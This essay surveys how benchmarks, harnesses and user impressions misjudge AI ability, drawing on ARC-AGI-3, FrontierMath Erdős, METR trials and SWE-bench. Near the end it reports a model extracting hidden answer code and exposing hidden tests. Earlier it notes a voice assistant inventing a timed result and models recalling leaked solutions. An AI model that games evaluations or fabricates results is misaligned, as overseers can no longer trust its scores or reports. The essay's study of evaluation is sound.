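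*The Model Says Walk*, a preprint by Yubo Li and colleagues, looked at why this happens and found that in six open-source models, the short distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as strongly as the goal of washing the car. "Walk if it's close" is good advice for almost every errand, and fails here only because the car has to come too. R&D World also reports that IBM Think considered the episode as much about ambiguous intentions as about reasoning. Someone could be going to the car wash to ask about prices, but few people would read the question that way.

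Reading a clock with hands is another skill that most people learn as children. The 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reports that the top model scored 50.1% on a test called ClockBench, compared with 90.1% for people. It also reports that a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The clock result is older than the best models in Humanity's First Exam and may well be out of date. A twelve-hour dial can show 720 different times to the minute, so a model that guessed would almost never be right. A model that reads half the clocks correctly therefore has some ability to read them, though that ability often fails.

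R&D World also describes a third case, in which a TikTok creator asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time him running a mile. He stopped it after a few seconds, and it reported a time of 10 minutes and 12 seconds. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a known issue and explained that the voice model had no tool for starting a timer. He thought a fix might take another year.

Two separate things went wrong here. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a model plus a harness, the software that writes its prompts, handles its answers and connects it to tools. The missing timer was a gap in the harness, and no model, however intelligent, could have timed the run without one. The model also made up a time, where a person without a watch would have said they couldn't time the run. Adding a timer would fix this request but wouldn't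 necessarily make the model more honest about other things it can't do.

### Where the mistakes come from

Some mistakes may start before the model does any reasoning. Software first splits text into tokens, which are often whole words or large parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A language model doesn't receive the letters themselves, so to count the letters in a word, it must have learned how its tokens are spelled. Many models take in pictures in a similar way. Software cuts the picture into small squares and converts each one into numbers, which may not clearly capture a faint detail such as a thin wisp of steam over a mug.

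The results of Humanity's First Exam fit this explanation. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31%, and miscounted objects for another 23%. The exam has more prompts with pictures than without, but even allowing for that, prompts with pictures led to roughly twice as many wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues also found that giving models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols, as we would expect if the models never received the detail they needed.

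Lost detail can't be the whole explanation. The top models could solve every family at least once in four tries, working from the same pictures each time. If converting the picture had removed the steam completely, the models could only have answered correctly by luck. It seems more likely that the information comes through weakly, or that the models have had too little practice using it.

A model's training data also affects which tasks are easy for it. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, demonstrates this with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He trained a small model of the same type as ChatGPT's only on solutions to a million randomly scrambled puzzles. It learned to solve 99.9% of new random puzzles. It can't have memorised their solutions, because the puzzle has more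 than ten trillion possible arrangements.

Bhatia then gave the model a puzzle that was one move from finished. It made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a puzzle that was already solved, where it only had to stop. The model was confident in its first wrong moves, giving them a probability of more than 97%.

Only about one in three million random puzzles is easy enough to be solved within 20 moves, so the million starting boards that the model trained on probably included none. A puzzle with one move left, which is where a child would naturally start, was unlike any this model had been given before.

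Every solution in the training data also reached a board one move from finished. The model had made that last move correctly thousands of times, but only after a long series of other moves, never as the first move. It could therefore make the move in one setting but not in another that looks identical to a person.

A toy model trained on only one puzzle can't show why a commercial chatbot miscounts mugs, because chatbots learn from a large part of everything people have written. Easy tasks are common in life but may be rare in writing. People publish proofs, but they seldom write down that a car has to be at the car wash before anyone can wash it.

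Later training may widen the gap. Developers improve models by having them attempt many problems and rewarding correct answers. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and Karpathy has argued that models become unusually strong around such subjects. His argument is plausible, but it explains the strengths better than the weaknesses. A computer can also easily check a count of the mugs in a picture if someone has labelled it, so developers could train models on counting too if they thought it worth the money.

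Results from science loosely fit the same idea. According to the AI Index, models reached 93% on GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions on which expert validators scored 81.2%. The best systems scored below 20% at replicating astrophysics papers. But replicating a paper takes many more steps than answering a GPQA question, so the difference could come from the length of the work as much as from the models' training data.

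### Missing ability or bad conditions?

In her Yale Review essay on jagged intelligence, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell takes strange failures as evidence that models generalize poorly, meaning that what they learn from one problem doesn't carry over to similar problems the way it would in a person. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that this is a fundamental problem.

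Her best evidence comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, whatever the size of the kiwis. All the models they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

Comparing many pairs of problems that differ only by an irrelevant remark gives stronger evidence than a single embarrassing answer. A pupil who understands how to add up fruit will ignore a remark about its size. If such a remark lowers a model's score, some of its correct answers to the original problems probably depended on the problem looking familiar rather than on working out what it was about.

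In *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against concluding too quickly that a model lacks an ability because it failed a task. They think a model may solve a problem competently by a method no person would use, and that people should distinguish a model's competence from its performance, as they do with each other.

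For example, researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it which of two sentences is grammatical, or by measuring which one it gives the higher probability. A model may answer wrongly and still give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Someone who only asked the question would miss what the model had learned about grammar.

The kiwi problem might also be unfair in this way. School problems rarely include unnecessary numbers, so a model or a pupil might reasonably treat the five small kiwis as relevant. Mitchell's essay doesn't report how people did on the altered problems, so it is hard to know how much of the drop is specific to models.

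Defenders of the models can also go wrong, because an ingenious one can find an excuse for any failure. An excuse therefore has to lead to a testable prediction. If the models failed because they treated every number as relevant, then telling them that some details may be irrelevant should bring their scores back up. If the scores stay low, the excuse was wrong, and Mitchell's explanation becomes more likely.

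Mitchell would probably welcome such an experiment. In her essay, she complains that AI researchers seldom use the experimental controls psychologists have developed for studying babies and animals, who also can't explain their answers. So she and the two philosophers largely agree about how to investigate a failure, but they differ more over what to assume beforehand.

Mitchell and Millière and Rathkopf could also all be right about the same mistake. Suppose a model tells someone who wants their car washed to walk to the car wash, but answers correctly when asked where the car must be to get washed. The model knows the relevant fact, so the failure doesn't show ignorance, as Millière and Rathkopf would point out. But it didn't apply the fact where it was needed, which is what Mitchell means by poor generalization. The user gets bad advice under either explanation.

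How much a failure proves depends on the claim being tested. One wrong count refutes the claim that a model always counts correctly. Testers need repeated tries to show that it counts unreliably, and to show that it can't count, they need failures that persist after they change the wording, the picture and the time allowed. Any of these results would be only weak evidence about the model's mathematical ability, although people often judge it by them.

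### Which failures have gone away?

In 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that bigger models would ever be dependable on easy tasks. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The larger models had improved mostly on questions that people find hard. They still made mistakes on easy ones, so users could not safely stop checking answers at any level of difficulty. The newer models also avoided fewer questions, and they gave wrong answers to some that older models had avoided.

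The strongest models of 2026 don't seem to follow that pattern. In Humanity's First Exam, the models with the best single-try scores were also among the most consistent, and the best model had the smallest gap between what it could do once and what it could do every time. Kelly (2026) adds in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that leading models made significant progress on the exam in six months.

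Failures with text and symbols seem to have declined the most. More reasoning time helps with them. They now make up a minority of the wrong answers, although the silly mistakes people first shared online included many errors in logic and arithmetic. Mistakes with pictures have lasted longer. Claude Fable 5's very low score in *An Exam for Active Observers* is more extreme than anything in Humanity's First Exam. The available figures for the car wash and the clocks are too old to show whether the newest models still fail those tasks.

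The exam also doesn't show whether there is now a kind of easy question whose answers users can stop checking, which is what Zhou and colleagues had hoped to find. Kelly and colleagues removed every question that all five of the early models answered correctly every time, and those questions would belong in that safe group.

Future versions of the exam will be selective in the same way. Google is running a public competition until 15 December 2026, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models get wrong, and the best entries will help shape the next edition. The exam will stay difficult as long as people can find such questions, even if each one takes much longer to find. The number of easy questions a person has to try before a model fails might be a better sign of progress.

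## How much ability can a test miss?

GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that GPT-6 Astra replaced, has at least three scores on the same 25 public games from ARC-AGI-3. It scored 13.3% in the benchmark's official harness. With two settings changed, it scored 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) reports a score of 100% in Tycho, a harness that Lehmann and Vahdati helped to build for the benchmark.

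The model was the same each time. Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that Sol was bad at learning unfamiliar games, when much of the problem was how the testers had set it up.

### Why failures prove less than successes

If a model solves a problem without help, cheating or a leaked answer, it can solve that problem. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have had a confusing prompt, too little time or a harness missing something it needed. A model may also underperform because of something in the model itself, such as a tendency from training to hold back on certain kinds of task.

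Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. If the model has it, her test will bring it out 60% of the time. If the model doesn't have it, it will pass by luck 1% of the time. After one test, the chance that the model has the ability is

after a pass: 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.01) ≈ 98%

after a failure: 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.99) ≈ 29%

The pass makes it almost certain that the model has the ability, while the failure still leaves more than a 25% chance that it does. If the model also fails a second test, with a different setup that is just as likely to miss the ability, the chance falls to about 14%.

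The asymmetry between passes and failures depends on these numbers. A model that knows nothing passes a four-option multiple-choice question 25% of the time, so a single pass would raise the chance that the model has the ability to only 71%. If the tester improves the setup enough to bring out the ability 95% of the time, a failure leaves only a 5% chance that the model has it. So a failure can be good evidence that the ability is missing, but only if the tester has tried hard to bring it out.

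### Wording and thinking time

The prompt is the easiest part of a test to change. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems. This raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of simple word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The model itself had not changed, so earlier testers had missed most of what it could do on these problems.

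Many current models reason step by step without being told to, so that sentence probably matters much less now. Wording can still help a model work within its harness. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, on 200 short episodes. In each one, Luna saw a fact early on and needed it much later to choose one of ten options. By then the harness had dropped the oldest parts of the conversation, including the fact, and Luna chose correctly 7.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

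Lencevicius then added one sentence to the prompt, inviting the model to include in its replies any context to carry forward. Luna's success rate rose to 28.5%. Its notes contained the fact in 21.5% of the episodes, and it used the fact correctly in all of those, but it still had to guess in the rest. With the full conversation available, Luna was right in all 200 episodes, so the test missed most of its ability even with the better prompt.

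Developers can usually also choose how long a model reasons before it replies. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Reasoning time had a larger effect on GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores in the official harness, now called the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. But more reasoning didn't always raise the score. Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning, twice its score at low effort.

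### Repeated tries and bigger budgets

The weaker models' results on Humanity's First Exam suggested that a single try can miss an ability that a model uses inconsistently. The same can happen in research mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Most came from Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician famous for posing hundreds of questions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's questions, picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

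Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other models solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five:

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
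|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved the first two problems every time, so a single attempt would have shown that it could solve them. It solved the other three only sometimes, and every solution to those three cost more than $300, so none would have counted under the official limit, however often Epoch had repeated the test. The larger budget seems to have mattered at least as much as the repetition, although Epoch changed both at once.

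Even the official result depended on how costs were calculated. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time, so Epoch's software used Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to reach the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Astra disproved problem 1 during the official run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count this because it had cost $405 at the correct prices. They acknowledge that the correction is imperfect. Astra could see the understated figure and paced its work accordingly, so it might have behaved differently if it had been shown the correct one.

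More attempts didn't help with most of the problems. Epoch tried 56 of the 63 unsolved ones two to five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. If every attempt had a 1.7% chance of success, 172 straight failures would happen only about 5% of the time. Astra may be able to solve a few of these problems, but it probably couldn't have solved a typical one at these budgets. The five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing across all attempts, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

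Two of 68 is the fairer number for comparing models, because all five models had the same limits and Epoch reports extra attempts only for Astra. Five of 68 is the better minimum for what Astra can do. Both may understate its mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. For example, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes another Erdős problem that an OpenAI model solved with an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the shorter proof could cite.

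Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as having been solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Many of the problems were evidently easier than the 3% score suggested, but this doesn't show that Astra could have solved them under Epoch's conditions.

A test can miss an ability because nobody has asked the right question. OpenAI announced in August that Astra had solved ten open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays a report that Sol and Claude Fable then proved one of these results in their ordinary chat interfaces. If the report is right, both models had an ability nobody had noticed. But people who know that an AI system has solved a problem have more reason to keep trying with other models,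 and their failures may go unreported. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that, with such evidence, "Successes are announced and failures are not."

### Tools

Tools can change a model's approach as well as its performance. When ARC Prize let Astra run code in a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra wrote a set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added others for combat and for predicting where the patrols would move. Sol also relied on code to score 100% in Tycho, which has the model write a program that simulates the game's rules and fix it when its predictions fail. That score is 62 points above Sol's best in OpenAI's simpler setup, but Tycho also keeps a complete record of play, so the gain can't all be attributed to tools.

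Extra tools don't always help. On OEIS Open, a similar benchmark of 492 conjectures about number sequences, researchers compared a basic agent with more elaborate ones. Some could delegate work to other agents and keep a to-do list, and some could search a large offline library of mathematics papers. Adamczewski and Bloom report that neither addition improved accuracy. A library doesn't help much if the model can't find the key idea or has already learned what the papers contain.

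### One model in two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's results from September 2026 are the clearest recent example of how much a harness matters. ARC Prize ran the model twice on the 55 "semi-private" games of ARC-AGI-3, which aren't publicly available. Its best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

These percentages depend on how many moves a system needs for each level, so they aren't the share of games solved. The scoring rule divides the human baseline by the system's number of moves and squares the result. A system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

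The harnesses differ in how they preserve Astra's earlier work. The Standard harness sends Astra a record of earlier moves and its visible replies, but discards its private reasoning after every move. Once the record is longer than 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest part. Astra can save what it has learned by writing notes in its replies, but it has to decide what will be useful later. The Provider Adapter preserves the private reasoning between moves and replaces old parts of the conversation with a summary, a process called compaction.

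ARC Prize tested both harnesses at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different levels of effort. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points when both use maximum effort and more than 80 at low effort. Thinking time matters a great deal in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the Provider Adapter, probably because the Standard harness makes the model work out much of the game again before every move. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

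ARC Prize now publishes both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard score compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system able to learn any skill as efficiently as a human, should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

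OpenAI had criticised the official harness in July, arguing that benchmarks never measure a model alone. It said its models are trained to use their earlier reasoning, which they can also access in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming assistant. Giving every model the same interface may therefore handicap some more than others. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its main point.

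François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he says he would allow general settings available to every customer, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. He acknowledges that comparisons become harder when companies use different settings, but considers this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

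Other critics thought the higher number gave Astra too much credit. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. That is a good reason to name the harness beside the score, but a weaker one for dismissing the score, because any developer can switch on the same features. The article objects more convincingly that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's score on that harness was 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol's.

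ARC Prize may also have misread some earlier failures because of the harness. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* observed that models could finish a level without learning the game, so they didn't apply what had worked. This looks like a failure to learn, but we might also expect it if the harness discards the model's reasoning after every move. Memory wasn't Sol's only problem, though. Even with its reasoning preserved, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

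Lencevicius tested which part of the Provider Adapter helps most, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. Gemini averaged 9.2 points in the Standard harness and 71.8 in the Provider Adapter. It reached 63.1 when the harness summarised old moves instead of dropping them but still discarded the private reasoning. This suggests that most of the gain came from remembering the game. But Lencevicius counted only one run for each game and setting, and two runs of the same game in the Standard harness scored 58 and 18, so the exact shares could easily be wrong. He had also chosen games where the gap between the two harnesses was known to be large. In ARC Prize's published runs on all 25 public games, Gemini won nine with the Provider Adapter and none with the Standard harness.

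His experiment with the forgotten facts gives firmer evidence about the cause. Luna was right in all 200 episodes when it could look up the fact again, even though the old conversation had been dropped. When it couldn't, its success rate fell to chance. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, showed the same contrast, succeeding 200 times with lookup and never without it. A harness that drops old information may therefore be harmless on one task and ruin the same model's performance on another.

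### Fine-tuning

Testers can also train a model further on examples of the task. *Continual-ARC* (2026) did this with Alibaba's Qwen model and tested it on 100 visual puzzles it hadn't practised. Before training, Qwen solved 31 of them in a simple setup without memory, but only 18 in a more elaborate harness, which it struggled to use. After training with expert guidance, it solved 47 to 52 in that harness.

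Part of what Qwen learned in training was how to use the harness, which had been hiding some of its ability. But the trained model did much better than the untrained one had in the simple setup, so the researchers conclude that it learned something about the puzzles too. By their measure, training helped about half as much on the unseen puzzles as on the practised ones. Both groups of puzzles shared the same basic building blocks, so we can't tell from this result whether the training would help with a very different kind of problem.

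Davidson and colleagues tried to put all these methods on one scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) by estimating how much more computing the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most of the methods matched the gain from more than five times the training computing, and some matched the gain from more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These estimates came from published results on older models, and testers can't use them as a single multiplier for every score. Astra, for example, gained 45 points from extra thinking in one harness and almost nothing in the other.

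### Does a harness reveal ability or supply it?

A higher score may come from the harness rather than from a hidden ability in the model. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people made. Any model would get full marks with this harness, whatever its own ability.

One way to tell the difference is to try the harness on new tasks. Replayed moves are useless in a game that nobody has recorded, while a better memory should help in many games. Lehmann and Vahdati measure this with what they call the harness adaptation gap:

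adaptation gap = gain on the tasks used for development − gain on unseen tasks

If Sol used the replay harness, it would gain 87 points on the public games and nothing on new ones, so the gap between the two gains would be 87 points. If a harness brings out a general ability, this gap should be close to zero.

Lehmann and Vahdati had models write their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, without human edits. Each model revised its harness twice after seeing the harness's results on five development games, and every version was also tested on twenty unseen games. Over 27 runs, the revisions added an average of 8.4 points on the development games but only 2.8 on the unseen ones. Two thirds of the apparent improvement therefore didn't carry over, and given the uncertainty, the true gain on unseen games could be zero. Individual runs varied widely, with one of Sol's harnesses improving from 29 to 54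 points on the unseen games and another falling from 44 to 22.

A harness may do better if the model can revise it during the game it is playing. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports clear benefits on ARC-AGI-3 from letting an agent develop its memory, skills and tools this way. This shows that the system can adapt to a game, but testing whether the revised harness is generally better would require using it on a different game.

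The *ARC-AGI-3* paper also argues that gains from specialised harnesses don't carry over. Researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tested them on the full public set. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% in one game without a harness and 97.1% with one, while in another game it scored 0% both ways. But neither game is among the three that the paper names as targets, so the example seems to show that a harness can help a lot in one unfamiliar game and not at all in another. It also shows that Opus's 0% without a harness in the first game didn't mean it was incapable of playing it.

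The Provider Adapter does well on this test. OpenAI designed retained reasoning and compaction for general use, and they contain no strategy for these games. The semi-private games were new tasks for those features, and Astra still gained at least 36 points, so most of that gain probably reflects ability that the Standard harness had hidden. Tycho's 100% is harder to interpret because its designers used the public games to choose between versions.

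Testing on new tasks can't always show whether an ability comes from the model or its harness. A calculator supplies the arithmetic even for sums that nobody has tried before. Another check is to put a different model in the same harness. If a weak model then does nearly as well as a strong one, the harness is probably supplying most of the ability. Lehmann and Vahdati tried this with Terra and Luna, two models that had scored very badly with their own harnesses. Using Sol's harnesses didn't raise their scores. Sol, in turn, scored close to zero in harnesses built by Claude Sonnet, so a good score required both a capable model and a suitable harness.

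The objection is also weaker if the model builds the harness itself. In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 compared excluding harnesses from ARC-AGI-3 to forbidding models to reason step by step on its predecessor, and predicted that models would learn to set up their own harness at the start of a task. Astra can already do something similar. The harnesses it wrote in Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment scored between 92.6 and 97.6. Astra had a general programming assistant, but no person had told it how to play the games.

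## When do scores and users' impressions overstate ability?

Test scores can overstate or understate a model's ability, and so can the impressions of people who use the model every day. Programmers are a good group to study because they use AI heavily and researchers can time their work.

### Programmers who felt faster

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each listed jobs that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the programmer could use AI for each job. When they could, most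 used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. The researchers calculated the effect of AI as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

and adjusted it for how difficult the programmers had expected each job to be. They also asked outside experts to predict the result.

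| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| The programmers beforehand | −24% |
| The programmers afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

After months of using the tools, the programmers still thought AI had cut their working time by 20%. The measured effect was a 19% increase, so their estimate was off by 39 percentage points. The true slowdown could have been much smaller, because the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, but even with a 2% slowdown their estimate would have been off by 22 points.

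The developers had a fair idea of which jobs would be long, and their predictions for individual jobs had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is harder to notice because nobody does the same job twice. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and perhaps easier work feels quicker.

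The slowdown doesn't mean that the models were bad at programming. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change on their own, but left out documentation or tests that the projects required. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and many said it lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. The programmers already had that knowledge, which made them hard to help. A newcomer might have saved time with the same suggestions.

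### Why the slowdown is out of date

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and the new ones took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero.

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the actual time savings were probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some jobs for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some participants worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a job had taken.

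Researchers can miss most of AI's benefit if participants leave some jobs out of a trial. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs of equal length, and AI would save no time on eight of them but cut the time for each of the other two by 90%. If she leaves those two out, the researchers will find no benefit, although AI would have saved her 18% of her time overall.

The first trial may have had a milder form of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not submitting jobs that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analysis of the second trial, tries to correct for the missing jobs and people. It estimates a 20% speed-up, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large one.

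By early 2026, AI was probably saving many programmers time, but they estimated much larger gains than any of the trials had measured. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. A respondent could sincerely give both answers. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of three days, when she would never have spent three days on it.

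METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. Nobody timed the respondents, so the survey doesn't show how large their errors were. METR received replies from only about 2% of the people it emailed, and those who replied may have been unusually keen on AI.

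### Leaked answers and faulty marking

Benchmark scores don't depend on users' impressions, but they can also mislead. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. A model gets a description of a problem and the code from before someone fixed it, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) then recommended that developers stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

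OpenAI asked experienced engineers to review 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 tries. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). One problem requires a change to a program that draws diagrams of code. Its hidden tests require a function named "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Another problem describes one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests check the fixes for three.

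These tests understate ability. If all 82 problems were impossible to pass without inside information, a model that solved every other problem would score 83.6%. The best score was already close to that.

However, some models already knew details of the problems or their solutions. Both are public, and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the option from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce details of some solutions. Gemini described one fix down to the line numbers when given only the problem's identification number.

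The two faults can make a comparison between models very unfair. A model that has never seen a problem may write a good fix but still fail because it chose the wrong name for a function, while a model that remembers the published fix passes. The benchmark then underrates the first model and may overrate the second.

OpenAI's audit couldn't show whether scores were too high or too low overall, because it examined problems that o3 often failed. Overly strict tests would turn up among those problems, but any tests that let bad fixes through would mostly be among the 362 problems that nobody audited.

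OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the tasks to be broken, while human engineers counted 249. Some broken tasks had overly strict tests or left out requirements, as in the older benchmark. Others tested too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers listed inadequate testing as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

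A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. Only 531 tasks were sound by the lower count of broken tasks, and 482 by the higher count, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, and perhaps more than 100. Fewer tasks than that had lenient tests on either count, so some of the passes must have come on tasks with misleading or incomplete instructions, or with tests that were too strict. The model may have guessed what the tests required from the surrounding code, which is a real skill, or it may have remembered the answer. OpenAI found some evidence of leaked solutions in this benchmark, though less than in the older one.

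If the tasks stayed the same, broken tasks alone can't explain the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%. Even if all 249 broken tasks had gone from a fail to a pass, that would add only 34 points. Models had clearly improved at the sound tasks too, although the final score is a poor guide to how many of those they could solve.

### One model, three estimates

A model can also cheat during the test. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it submitted work that included a way to reveal the hidden tests.

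METR was trying to measure Sol's time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. In June, METR (2026) reported three estimates, depending on what it did with the attempts in which it had detected cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
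| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model tries twenty tasks that would each take a person 30 hours. It solves six honestly, cheats on eight and fails six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester discards those eight attempts. The same attempts would therefore put the model's time horizon below, above or at exactly 30 hours, respectively.

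The estimate was also uncertain because there were few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate's interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

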